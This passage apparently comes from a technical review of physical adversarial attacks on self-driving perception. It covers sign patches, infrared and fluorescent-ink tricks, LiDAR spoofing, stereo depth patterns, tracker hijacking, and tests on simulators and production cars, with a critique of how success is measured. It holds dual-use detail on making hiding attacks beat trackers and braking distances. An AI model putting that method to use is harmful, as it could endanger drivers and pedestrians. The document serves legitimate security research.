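Bagley and colleagues' pedestrian test, which used cardboard cut-outs, went no farther than 9 m. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that existing patches often become unreliable when the light, distance or person's pose changes. Their method is designed to move the detector's box off the person as well as lower its confidence. This complicates scoring, because a misplaced box may count as a miss even though the car has detected a person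 nearby. Pedestrian tests should therefore report how far the box is from the person as well as whether the detector found a person.

### What separate positions leave out

The next table compares the main tests by frame success rate.

| Test | Range | Target model | Samples per position | Clean control | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, heavy pattern | Far, medium and near | Faster R-CNN | 7 to 28 frames per distance in each setting | Yes, but a smaller sign | 63% |
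| Eykholt and colleagues, outdoors | Up to 9.1 m | YOLO v2 | One rate for the whole range | None reported | 63.5% to 72.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, strong patterns, photographs | 1.5 to 12.2 m, 0° to 60° | Faster R-CNN | One reported result | None reported | 73% to 93% |
| Chen and colleagues, strong patterns, drives | From about 61 m | Faster R-CNN | One video per pattern | Real sign in the same frames | Over 99% |
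| Zhao and colleagues, hiding | 5 to 25 m, 0° to 60° | YOLO v3 | Video of each 5 m band and angle | Yes | 60% at 0°, 83% at 60° |
| *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, stop sign | 0 to 30 m, face-on | Seven detectors | Video of each 5 m band | No real sign for comparison | 64% to 100% |
| Kühr and colleagues, stop sign | 5, 10, 15 and 20 m | YOLO11 | 30 seconds of video per shape | Display switched off | 0% at 5 m, 100% at 15 and 20 m |
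| *The Outline of Deception* | 0.5 to 1.5 m, small prints | GTSRB-CNN classifier | 18 photographs per sign type over nine positions | Yes | 78.3% |

The success rates can't be ranked, because the tests differ in range, detector and definition of success. The number of samples can also mislead. If an attack works in every one of n independent trials, the lowest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

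lowest plausible rate = 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

One successful photograph is consistent with a true success rate as low as 5%, while 20 successes in 20 trials would put the rate at 86% or more, provided the trials are independent. A 30-second video from a fixed camera at 30 frames per second contains 900 frames, but they share the same light, camera position and placement of the attack. They can show whether a spinning display flickers, but not what would happen if someone set up the test again. To find that out, the tester has to move the sign and camera and put them back between trials.

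The choice of distances can also change the result. When Kühr and colleagues put a 15 cm display showing two sectors on a speed limit sign, ResNet-50 misread it in 0% of frames at 5 m, 88% at 10 m, 1% at 15 m and 4% at 20 m. A test at only 5, 15 and 20 m would have made the attack look almost harmless. Zhao and colleagues avoided such gaps by filming continuously through each distance band, but an average over a 5 m band can still hide a short stretch where the attack always works.

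Testing each position separately also cannot show whether errors in successive frames are correlated. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames at every distance, and the car accepts the sign once the detector finds it in at least six frames of a ten-frame block. If the errors are independent, the car has a 17% chance of accepting the sign in any one block and about a 60% chance over five blocks. If the attack instead works or fails for a whole approach, the chance is 40% regardless of the number of blocks. In both cases, a grid test would measure the same 60% attack success rate at every position.

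## Tests at measured driving speeds

Tests at fixed positions miss the effects of the car's movement. Speed can weaken an attack by blurring the image, or help a hiding attack by giving the detector fewer frames to recover. It also makes the view change faster and requires the car to decide earlier whether to brake. An attacker using a light or laser must also keep it aimed at the car as it moves. Simple geometry gives the size of several of these effects, and a few studies have measured attack success at known speeds.

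### How much a moving car blurs a sign

While the camera's shutter is open, the sign moves across the image. With a forward-facing camera on a straight road, the sign's distance from the centre of the image is the focal length times its sideways distance, divided by its distance along the road. Over a short exposure, that position shifts by:

blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × sideways distance × speed × exposure time ÷ distance²

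At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure. For the camera assumed earlier, with a focal length of 1,200 pixels and a sign 3 m to the side, the formula gives:

| Distance to sign | Pixels on target | Blur | Width of the smear on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 20 | 0.2 pixels | 0.9 cm |
| 30 m | 30 | 0.6 pixels | 1.4 cm |
| 20 m | 45 | 1.3 pixels | 2.1 cm |
| 10 m | 90 | 5 pixels | 4.2 cm |
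| 5 m | 180 | 20 pixels | 8.3 cm |

At 10 m, the smear would wipe out stripes 2 cm wide but leave most of a 15 cm block intact. At 30 m, the smear is narrower than the 2.5 cm of sign that one pixel covers, so the camera's resolution removes more detail than motion blur does. Blur therefore protects the car mainly at short distances, where the car should already have decided to brake.

Driving faster does not change this. Blur grows in proportion to speed but shrinks with the square of the distance, and a faster car has to decide much farther from the sign. At 80 km/h, it has to decide at about 105 m, where the same exposure blurs the sign by less than a tenth of a pixel.

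A measurement in *TPatch* (2024) also suggests that forward motion causes little blur. The paper describes a patch meant to stay harmless until an attacker causes a particular kind of blur in the camera. To check whether ordinary driving could activate the patch, the researchers drove at 40 to 60 km/h in low light and matched the recorded blur to a simulated one. Blur of that strength activated the patch in none of 500 images. Blur five times as strong, which they equated with 200 to 300 km/h, activated it in 5.2%. They did not test whether blur stops an ordinary printed attack.

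Unlike driving straight, turning blurs near and distant objects alike, because it rotates the camera. A car turning at 10° per second shifts the whole image by about 2 pixels in 10 milliseconds. At 46 m, that is a tenth of the sign's width and eight times the blur from driving straight at 50 km/h. Vibration can have a similar effect. Dim light makes all this blur worse, because the camera needs a longer exposure.

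### Fewer frames and a faster change of view

Driving faster gives the camera fewer frames, but that does not in itself lower the frame success rate. At a steady speed, the camera takes frames at even intervals along the road, so tripling the speed removes two-thirds of the frames at every distance. If an attack works from 30 to 20 m from the sign and fails over the last 20 m, it succeeds in a third of the frames at both 10 and 30 km/h. The faster drive only makes the estimate less certain, because a camera running at 30 frames per second takes 108 frames instead of 324.

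Speed can still change the approach success rate. In the earlier example of an attack that hides a sign in 60% of frames, with independent errors, the car had a 17% chance of accepting the sign in each ten-frame block. A 14 m stretch of road gives the car three blocks at 50 km/h but only one full block at 100 km/h. Its chance of accepting the sign in that stretch therefore falls from 42% to 17%, although the frame success rate is still 60%. Higher speed helps the attacker here but would hinder an appearing attack, because the car would have fewer frames in which to detect the false sign.

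The viewing angle also changes faster at higher speeds, but again mostly close to the sign. At 50 km/h, it changes by about 0.7° between frames at 10 m from the sign and by 0.04° at 46 m. The rate of change doesn't affect a detector that processes each frame separately, but it may affect software that tracks objects from frame to frame.

Attackers have begun to optimise patterns over moving scenes. *MotionPatch* (2026) does this for pedestrians who walk, run or leap in reconstructed driving scenes. Its success rate fell by 25 percentage points when the optimisation left out movement, and by 10 points when it left out a term targeting frames in which the detector briefly detects the pedestrian again. These tests varied the pedestrian's movement, so they do not measure the effect of vehicle speed. But voting over several frames would be less able to correct an attack that leaves fewer of these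 brief detections.

### Altered signs at up to 30 km/h

The drives by Zhao and colleagues past their altered stop sign and their fake one gave these frame success rates at each speed:

| Attack and road | 6 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, straight road | 75% | 72% |
| Hiding, left turn at a crossroad | 64% | 60% |
| Appearing, straight road | 63% | 76% |
| Appearing, left turn at a crossroad | 81% | 78% |

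Three of the rates fell by 3 or 4 points and one rose by 13. At 30 km/h the 25 m approach lasts 3 seconds, or about 90 frames at 30 frames per second. If those frames were independent, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way, and it is larger because neighbouring frames are far from independent. The small falls are therefore no evidence that speed matters, and the rise may be chance as well. The results also include no drives past a clean sign.

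Zimmer and colleagues ran a larger test of their near-infrared attack. They mounted a camera at the rear-view mirror, started 30 m from the sign and drove past it at 10 and 30 km/h. They had made ten patterns for each of five scenarios and recorded a video for each one. The table shows the share of cropped frames in which the attack worked. The first column comes from an outdoor test with the vehicle parked and the camera about 4 m from the sign.

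| Scenario | Parked | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign misread | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign hidden from a detector | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The average success rate fell from 90.8% at 10 km/h to 88.5% at 30 km/h. Most of the decline came from the stop sign, whose rate dropped by 12 points, while the hiding attack improved by 6 points. Zimmer and colleagues attributed the fluctuations to slight differences in the driving path and to experiments that lasted several hours. They had also optimised the patterns over views that included motion blur, so an attack that ignored blur might weaken more as speed increases.

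As a control, the researchers checked that the model still read the sign correctly under a plain infrared spot with no pattern. This is a better control than an unlit sign because it separates the effect of the pattern from that of the light. However, it does not give the model's error rate without an attack at each speed.

Unlike many tests, this one covered the distance at which a car must decide to brake. With the delay and gentle braking assumed earlier, a car travelling at 30 km/h must decide about 20 m before the stopping point. Only a third of the frames come from between 30 and 20 m, so the attack could have failed in nearly half of those and still worked in 84.5% of all frames.

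The main evidence that speed reduces attack success comes from *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which tested signs marked with fluorescent ink that shows up under an ultraviolet lamp. The researchers drove a Tesla Model Y with a dashcam along a closed road and ran each frame through two detectors and four classifiers on a separate computer. An attack succeeded against a detector if it reported a stop sign on a blank sign, and against a classifier if it misread a real sign.

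| Speed | YOLO v3 | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | VGG13 | CNN | GoogleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 98% | 91% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 km/h | 96% | 90% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| 10 km/h | 91% | 85% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 87% |
| 15 km/h | 83% | 77% | 93% | 87% | 97% | 83% |

Attack success fell for all six models, so random error in any one of them is unlikely to explain the drop. But all six may have processed the same few drives, in which case a single change in light or route would affect all six results. The table omits the number of drives and frames, and the clean result at each speed.

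The paper attributes the decline to rapid changes in angle and to reflections from the ink. Since the models processed frames one at a time, a faster change of angle should not matter unless it blurs the image. Reflections should not differ with speed either, because they depend on the car's position, and a car passes through the same positions at 5 and 15 km/h. Blur could explain some of the decline if most of the frames came from close range. With the camera and exposure assumed earlier, the blur at 15 km/h would be 1.5 pixels at 10 m and 6 pixels at 5 m.

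A control test with unaltered signs would help in different ways for the two kinds of model. YOLO v3 may also detect real stop signs less often at 15 km/h, in which case the fake sign's detection rate would fall no more than a real sign's. For the classifiers, a lower attack success rate means they read the true sign correctly more often at higher speed. If blur caused this, it must have degraded the ink pattern more than the sign itself.

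Tests with pedestrians have been run at even lower speeds. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test with a standing person filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h, little more than walking pace. When the person held a blank sheet of paper, which is a good control, the detector found them reliably, with over 90% confidence. It failed completely when the sheet carried the attack pattern.

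### Half a second of false depth

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) studied stereo cameras, which use two side-by-side lenses to estimate distance. The software matches each point in the left image to the same point in the right one and calculates distance from the shift between them. A repeating pattern offers several similar matches, so the software may choose the wrong one. With one commercial camera, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than it was.

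In their driving evaluation, an attack lasting 0.5 seconds could trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. They also showed that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h, though in the CARLA simulator. At that speed, a car travels 5.6 m in half a second, and a camera running at 30 frames per second captures 15 frames. Driving faster leaves the camera fewer frames of the attack, but this offers little protection when the attack needs only half a second.

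*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes tests in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled facility. In one driving scenario, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, warned that unexpected hard braking could endanger the vehicles behind. She also said such errors can happen without an attacker. A striped fence, for example, can confuse the software, so a clean control for this attack should include ordinary repeating patterns as well as plain surfaces.

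The simulated result is weaker evidence about speed than a real drive would be. A simulator can reproduce the geometry and frame timing, but it includes vibration, exposure and blur only to the extent that someone has modelled them.

### Following a car at 60 km/h

The fastest real-world driving tests were done on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In a spoofing attack, the attacker fires a laser at the sensor to make it detect false objects or miss real ones. These experiments show whether an attacker can keep the laser aimed at a fast-moving car, but not how a printed sign would perform, because the attack doesn't alter any object.

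*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of LiDAR attacks, explains that the attacker must synchronise the false signal with the vehicle's motion in real time. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of a laser, and vibration and the changing distance made it difficult to attack from a following car. The researchers kept the target below 10 km/h for safety and made five 40 m runs. Their hiding attack succeeded more than 80% of the time as long as the attacker was within 4 m.

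Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, went much faster. On a private road, they drove a car towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h and four times at each speed. A roadside laser tried to hide the pedestrian from the car's LiDAR. The next table gives the success rates for one of their sensors, by distance from the pedestrian:

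| Speed | 0 to 10 m | 10 to 20 m | 20 to 30 m | 30 to 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 59% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| 20 km/h | 65% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| 30 km/h | 67% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 km/h | 71% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 km/h | 93% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 km/h | 85% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Pedestrian detected without an attack | 50% | 100% | 100% | 76% to 100% |

The attack's success rate did not fall as speed increased. Within 20 m, it was highest at 50 and 60 km/h, though the detector missed the pedestrian half the time within 10 m even without an attack. The faster runs also contain little data. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second makes about six scans while a car at 60 km/h covers 10 m, or about 24 over four runs. The 96% success rate at 60 km/h would then mean one failure in about 24 scans.

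Sato and colleagues compared these results with a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, which assumes hard braking and no delay. With a delay and gentle braking, the car would need about 63 m to stop. Their measurements began at 70 m, so they cover this case too.

With a second sensor, the attack was counted as successful in 40% to 50% of cases between 20 and 30 m, depending on speed, but the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of cases without an attack, so the attack had no visible effect at that range. Between 50 and 60 m, the detector always found the pedestrian without an attack, and the attack succeeded in every case at all six speeds. Sato and colleagues found no strong link between speed and success for this sensor either.

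An earlier experiment by the same group supports this finding. Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical LiDAR Spoofing Attack against Vehicles Driving at Cruising Speeds*, reported 94.4% success at 10 km/h and 92.9% at 35 km/h. According to Sato and colleagues, other researchers had attacked approaching LiDARs at no more than 5 km/h. Better tracking of the car removed that limit, which suggests that the limit came from the attackers' equipment rather than the car's perception.

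### Whether speed itself protects the car

The fastest of these real drives past altered signs were at about 30 km/h, close to the 20 mph limit of the first drive-by tests in 2017. Real cars have reached 60 km/h only in the LiDAR experiments, which took place on a private road with detection software that processed recorded or live data but did not steer the car. The stereo attack has been simulated at up to 40 km/h. No test above 60 km/h seems to have appeared in 2026. Kühr and colleagues filmed their infrared display from fixed distances that year, and *Beyond Crash* (2026), which studies attacks that divert a car from its route, used a small model car for its physical test.

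These limits are weak evidence of where attacks stop working. Zimmer and colleagues cited safety as their reason for not going above 30 km/h, and *PhantomLiDAR* gives the same reason for staying below 10 km/h.

These studies have not shown that speed alone reduces attack success. Two of the three sign studies found no consistent change between slow driving and 30 km/h. The fluorescent-ink study found a clear decline at even lower speeds, but it lacked the repeated drives and clean signs needed to identify the cause. If blur caused the decline, the effect should be greatest near the sign and largely disappear at the braking decision distance. Success rates by distance at each speed would test this, but only the LiDAR studies report them.

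A higher speed certainly increases the distance at which a car must decide to stop. At 60 km/h, a car braking gently must decide 63 m before a stop sign. At that distance, the sign is 14 pixels wide and a 10-millisecond exposure blurs it by less than a fifth of a pixel. A parked car 63 m away would record almost the same image, apart from vibration. Researchers can therefore test much of what happens at 60 km/h without driving at that speed, but they must test from farther away than the 25 or 30 m at which the recent sign tests began.

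## Closed-loop tests and cars on sale

A car can miss a stop sign in many frames and still stop for it. Detections pass through a tracker, a planner and a controller before they affect the brakes, and many cars also store signs they have already detected. A closed-loop test includes these steps by using the perception output to steer and brake the vehicle, so errors change what the camera captures next.

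### From a missed frame to a missed stop

A tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the common design, in which the tracker estimates each object's position and velocity and predicts where its box will be in the next frame. It pairs the prediction with the detected box that overlaps it best, then corrects the estimate. The planner uses the tracked objects to decide whether to stop, and the controller applies the brakes.

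The tracker filters out brief errors by following an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and dropping it only after several consecutive misses. Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of 6 detections and 60 misses for a camera at 30 frames per second. An attack that only hides a tracked sign must therefore succeed for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues translate this into a frame success rate of over 98%, because an attack that fails once every 60 frames never produces that run. They knew of no attack that came close to this rate.

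That conversion assumes the failures are evenly spread. At 50 km/h, the approach from 60 m to 10 m contains 108 frames, so an attack could produce 60 misses in a row with a success rate of only 56%. But the car travels 28 m in 60 frames. If the tracker picks up the sign at 60 m, even a perfect attack cannot make the tracker drop it before the car reaches 46 m, where it must decide to brake gently.

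The 98% figure also applies only to an object the car is already tracking. A printed pattern is on the sign from the first frame, so it can stop the tracker from ever picking up the sign. If the pattern hides the sign in 60% of frames and the errors are independent, the detector has about a 6% chance of finding the sign six times in a row during the 30 frames between 60 m and 46 m.

Trackers also differ in how many missed frames they allow before dropping an object. According to Wang and colleagues, two widely used open driving systems have low limits, six frames for Baidu Apollo and five for Autoware. A tracker with a limit this low is much easier to defeat than one that waits for 60 missed frames.

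### Turning the tracker against the car

Jia and colleagues also developed an attack, tracker hijacking, that exploits the tracker's predictions. It removes the object's true box and creates a false one slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the same object. The tracker then estimates that the object is moving sideways. When the attack ends, the real object no longer overlaps the predicted box. The old track drifts on for up to 60 frames, and the real object must be detected six times before it gets a new track. A parked car could seem to cut in front for two seconds, or a car ahead could disappear for 0.2 seconds.

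The attack was tested on 20 video clips of real driving, with YOLO v3 as the detector. It needed to fool only two or three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded at most about 25% of the time. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in three frames, so a pattern using this attack could work over a far narrower viewing range than a hiding attack needs.

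But this would be hard to do with a printed pattern, which stays the same from frame to frame and would have to produce a false box in the right place at the right moment. The experiment was digital and computed a new pattern for each frame. Jia and colleagues left physical tests for later. They also tested vehicles rather than stop signs, and counted an attack as successful when the tracker lost the object, whether or not a car would have braked or crashed.

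### Simulated drives with measured detection rates

Wang and colleagues tested whether existing hiding attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They argued that earlier researchers had evaluated the detector without a "system model", which has three parts:

- The driving system covers tracking, planning and control as well as detection.
- The vehicle model includes how quickly the car can brake and where its camera sits.
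- The driving scenario sets the speed, the lane, the position of the sign and what counts as a violation, in this case crossing the stop line.

Wang and colleagues compared three attacks. RP2 is Eykholt and colleagues' Robust Physical Perturbations, SIB comes from Zhao and colleagues' *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE is a 2022 attack on traffic sign recognition. They reproduced RP2 and FTE and used sign images that the SIB team supplied.

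They measured how often each detector found the printed signs on a real road, as in the YOLO v2 test described earlier. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign. The software took the sign's true position from the simulator and randomly discarded detections to match the detection rate measured at each distance on the real road. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

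| Detector | Attack | Average frame success rate | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

None of the attacks caused a violation, because the tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance (about 15 m at 30 mph). SIB hid the sign from YOLO v3 in most frames beyond 20 m, but YOLO v3 still found it 90.4% of the time between 15 and 20 m.

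Zero violations in ten runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 26%. The result also depends on hard braking, since the distances in the paper imply that the car brakes at about 6 m/s² with no delay. In a later check at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues varied the tracker settings and the braking. At 6 m/s², the original FTE attack again caused no violations. At 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Some of these failures may have been caused by the detector's short range, because YOLO v5 detected the clean sign in only about half of frames at 30 to 35 m. They gave no results for a clean sign under gentle braking.

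### Matching the attack to the approach

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two faults in how attackers had used EOT. The first was sampling sign sizes evenly, although a car's camera records far more frames of a small sign than of a large one. The inverse-square rule given earlier follows from the pinhole formula. If a sign of width L starts D₀ away and the car travels at speed v, with a camera taking η frames per second, then after F frames the distance is D₀ − vF/η. With a focal length of f pixels, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign is s pixels wide is therefore:

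F = (D₀ − fL/s) × η/v

Differentiating gives the number of frames per pixel of width:

dF/ds = ηfL ÷ (vs²)

The attacker should sample each sign width s, in pixels, in proportion to 1/s². A sign 30 pixels wide gets nine times as many samples as one 90 pixels wide. Speed changes the total number of frames but not these proportions, so the same rule works at any constant speed.

The second fault was ignoring the vehicle when choosing the range of sign sizes. Wang and colleagues limited the sizes to those in the system-critical range, which ends at the car's minimum braking distance. In a simulated test of RP2, they compared a pattern optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide with one optimised for 30 to 416 pixels. At 15 to 20 m, the narrower-range pattern hid the sign in 81.1% of frames and the wider-range pattern in 1.0%. The wider range helped at 4 to 5 m, where its pattern hid the sign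 in 98.6% of frames, but the car could not have stopped in time from that distance.

The combined method, SysAdv, fixes both faults. The next table shows the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line, excluding speeds at which it did not always stop for a clean sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New sampling only | New range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
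| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | | 0% | 20% | 28% | 72% |

The paper's figure for the rise in the violation rate, "by around 70%", is in percentage points, because every original rate was zero and a relative increase would be undefined. Its figures for the rise in the frame success rate, 33% overall and 122% within the critical range, are relative increases. In the critical range, the average rose from about 31% to 69%.

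RP2's average frame success rate rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%, but its violation rate rose from 0% to 100%. Most of the difference came from the critical range, where its frame success rate rose from 33.1% to 84.6%.

Higher speed can also help a hiding attack. FTE's violation rate against YOLO v5 rose from 10% at 25 mph to 100% at 35 mph. At 25 mph the car can still stop by braking hard from about 10 m away, so the attack has to keep working until the car is that close. Even the 10% rate required an extra smoothness penalty, because without it the pattern hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames at 10 to 15 m.

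Stop signs may be an unusually hard target. When Wang and colleagues applied the same approach to a patterned T-shirt that hides pedestrians from detection, the original attack already caused a collision in about 47% of runs, and their version in about 82%. They did not report a collision rate for pedestrians in ordinary clothes.

In all of these drives, the software discarded detections independently, but real misses often come in runs. Long runs of misses would make it easier to delete a track, while long runs of detections would make it easier to create one, so discarding detections independently could bias the violation rate either way. The attackers also had full access to the detectors, which they would not usually have for a car on sale.

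### Four production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial sign-recognition system in real driving. Several of the researchers behind the simulated drives ran a broader test for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five possible models without revealing which four they had tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

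The researchers made hiding patterns with RP2, SIB and FTE, using YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as stand-ins for the cars' unknown software. They placed stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on the roof of a car park and drove towards them from about 50 m at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. They repeated each test three times, and the cars displayed the clean signs every time.

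| Car | Signs it recognises | Attack combinations tested | Combinations that worked | Remembers a sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 12 | 2, both on the stop sign | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), though each succeeded in all three runs. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on models other than the ones used to make the patterns. These reported rates poorly predicted which attacks would work on a real car. FTE had the highest rate (89.8%) but failed in all ten combinations, while RP2 had the lowest (18.9%) and produced one of the two successes.

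Three failures in three runs are consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%, so they are weak evidence about any single combination. The overall pattern is more convincing, since all 84 runs of the other 28 combinations failed. The researchers estimate that their findings cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because the figure counts all sales by the five candidate brands, including the one they did not test, and assumes that one model can represent each brand.

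### How memory affects hiding and appearing

To test the cars' memory, the researchers parked each one, displayed a clean sign for one to three seconds and then hid it for up to a minute. They then drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars responded in every trial as if the sign were still there. A tracker typically keeps a missing object for less than three seconds, but these cars stored the sign's location until they had passed it.

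A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed in every stretch of road long enough for the car to store the sign. An appearing attack has to succeed in only one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* turns this into two formulas:

hiding success = f₁<sup>k</sup> × f₂<sup>k</sup> × … × fₙ<sup>k</sup>

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁)<sup>k</sup> × (1 − f₂)<sup>k</sup> × … × (1 − fₙ)<sup>k</sup>

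Here f₁ to fₙ are the frame success rates in n equal distance bands. The exponent k = d ÷ (nvt) is the number of chances the car has to store the sign in each band, where d is the total distance, v the speed and t the time the car needs to store a sign. With five chances in total and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%.

The formulas give 45.1% for SIB's hiding attack and 87.6% for its appearing attack, both on the detector they were designed for, although the hiding attack had a much higher frame success rate. RP2's hiding attack, which averages 56.8% over 30 m, falls to 6.6%.

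Because of the exponent, an attack is also less likely to succeed when the car is moving slowly. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames throughout the last 30 m, and the car needs one second to store the sign. Under the formula, the attack has an 82% chance of success at 35 mph but only 24% at 5 mph, the speed of the rooftop tests. The same patterns might have succeeded more often at normal road speeds.

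The formula also underestimates the success of hiding attacks when the car has to stop rather than just display the sign, because it includes the last few metres, where a detection comes too late for braking. For RP2 at 25 mph, if storing a sign takes one second, the formula gives a success rate of 11% over the full 30 m but 44% if the last 10 m are left out. Reducing the storage time to 0.2 seconds has an even larger effect, lowering the 44% to under 2%, which is consistent with the absence of violations in the simulated drives.

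Memory cannot explain every failed attack on production cars. No attack worked on C1, which had no memory for signs, and the only car that the attacks fooled did have one. Patterns made for YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN may not work on most commercial detectors. The researchers therefore call memory only one potential major factor.

A later appearing attack did much better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested its DiffSign posters on two production cars, with ten drives per scenario. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing warning in 97% of drives. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so that one success could not carry over to the next drive. The 97% cannot be compared directly with the 6.67% for hiding, because the patterns and possibly the cars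 were different, but memory would be expected to make appearing attacks succeed more often than hiding attacks.

An appearing attack can fool the detector too late to affect driving. In closed-loop CARLA runs, DiffSign made the car stop in all ten trials, while SIB and two versions of another earlier attack never did. The paper attributes this mainly to range, as the car recognised SIB's poster only when close to it. The memory formula would count that late detection as a success, because it does not account for whether the car still has time to respond.

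### Models that drive directly from camera images

Some newer systems use an end-to-end driving model, which turns camera images directly into a planned path or steering and braking commands. These systems have no separate sign detector or tracker, so the model's errors may reach the controls with less filtering.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* tested three such systems in CARLA. Patches made all three cars stop, but attempts to steer them out of their lane failed. Two, TCP and NEAT, override the model's planned direction if it differs too much from the direction to the next GPS point on the route. When the researchers disabled this rule, the patch made TCP's car leave its lane, while NEAT's controller still prevented an error. They calculated that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated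 town.

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (March 2026), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested three driving models that combine vision with language. One patch, on a bus shelter, was meant to make a car accelerate towards a pedestrian at 30 km/h. Another, on a billboard, was meant to make it turn towards a barrier at 85 km/h. The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack.

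Fernandez and colleagues sampled a frame every half second and found that the errors lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average. If those frames were also half a second apart, the models gave wrong advice for more than three seconds, too long for a vote over a short window to correct. But the success rates are per frame and based on the recommended action, so they do not show how many drives would have ended in a collision.

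*Beyond Crash* measured complete drives. The attacker drives ahead of the target with a screen on the back of their car and changes the image in response to the target's behavior. In simulation, this diverted the target to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attacker can keep the screen at a fairly steady distance and angle from the target, which avoids much of the difficulty of using a roadside sign.

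Results vary between models. *Off the Rails* (2026) scored end-to-end planners on recorded driving scenes. A patch designed to work across many scenes lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%. The paper attributes the small effect to the difficulty of making such a patch rather than to the planner's robustness, because digital attacks on the same planner did substantial damage. This was not a closed-loop test, since the recorded scenes do not change in response to the planner's decisions.

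### What simulators and production cars can show

A simulator lets researchers repeat the same approach, change one setting at a time and cause crashes safely. They can also distinguish model errors from driving errors. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), for example, put patterned T-shirts on simulated pedestrians, then checked whether the car's software reported a stop sign and whether the car came to a complete stop. Since a car may also stop for an ordinary pedestrian, the second measure needs a control in which the pedestrians wear plain clothes.

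The main weakness of simulation is how it renders the pattern. In the CARLA tests of end-to-end systems, a patch optimised without correcting for the simulator's lighting failed to stop the car driven by TCP, while a corrected patch stopped it in all three trials. A failed attack may therefore reflect poor rendering rather than a robust car. The successful result also calls for caution because of the simplified lighting described earlier. Wang and colleagues avoided the rendering problem by using detection rates from real video, but their method did not preserve the real sequence of errors from frame to frame.

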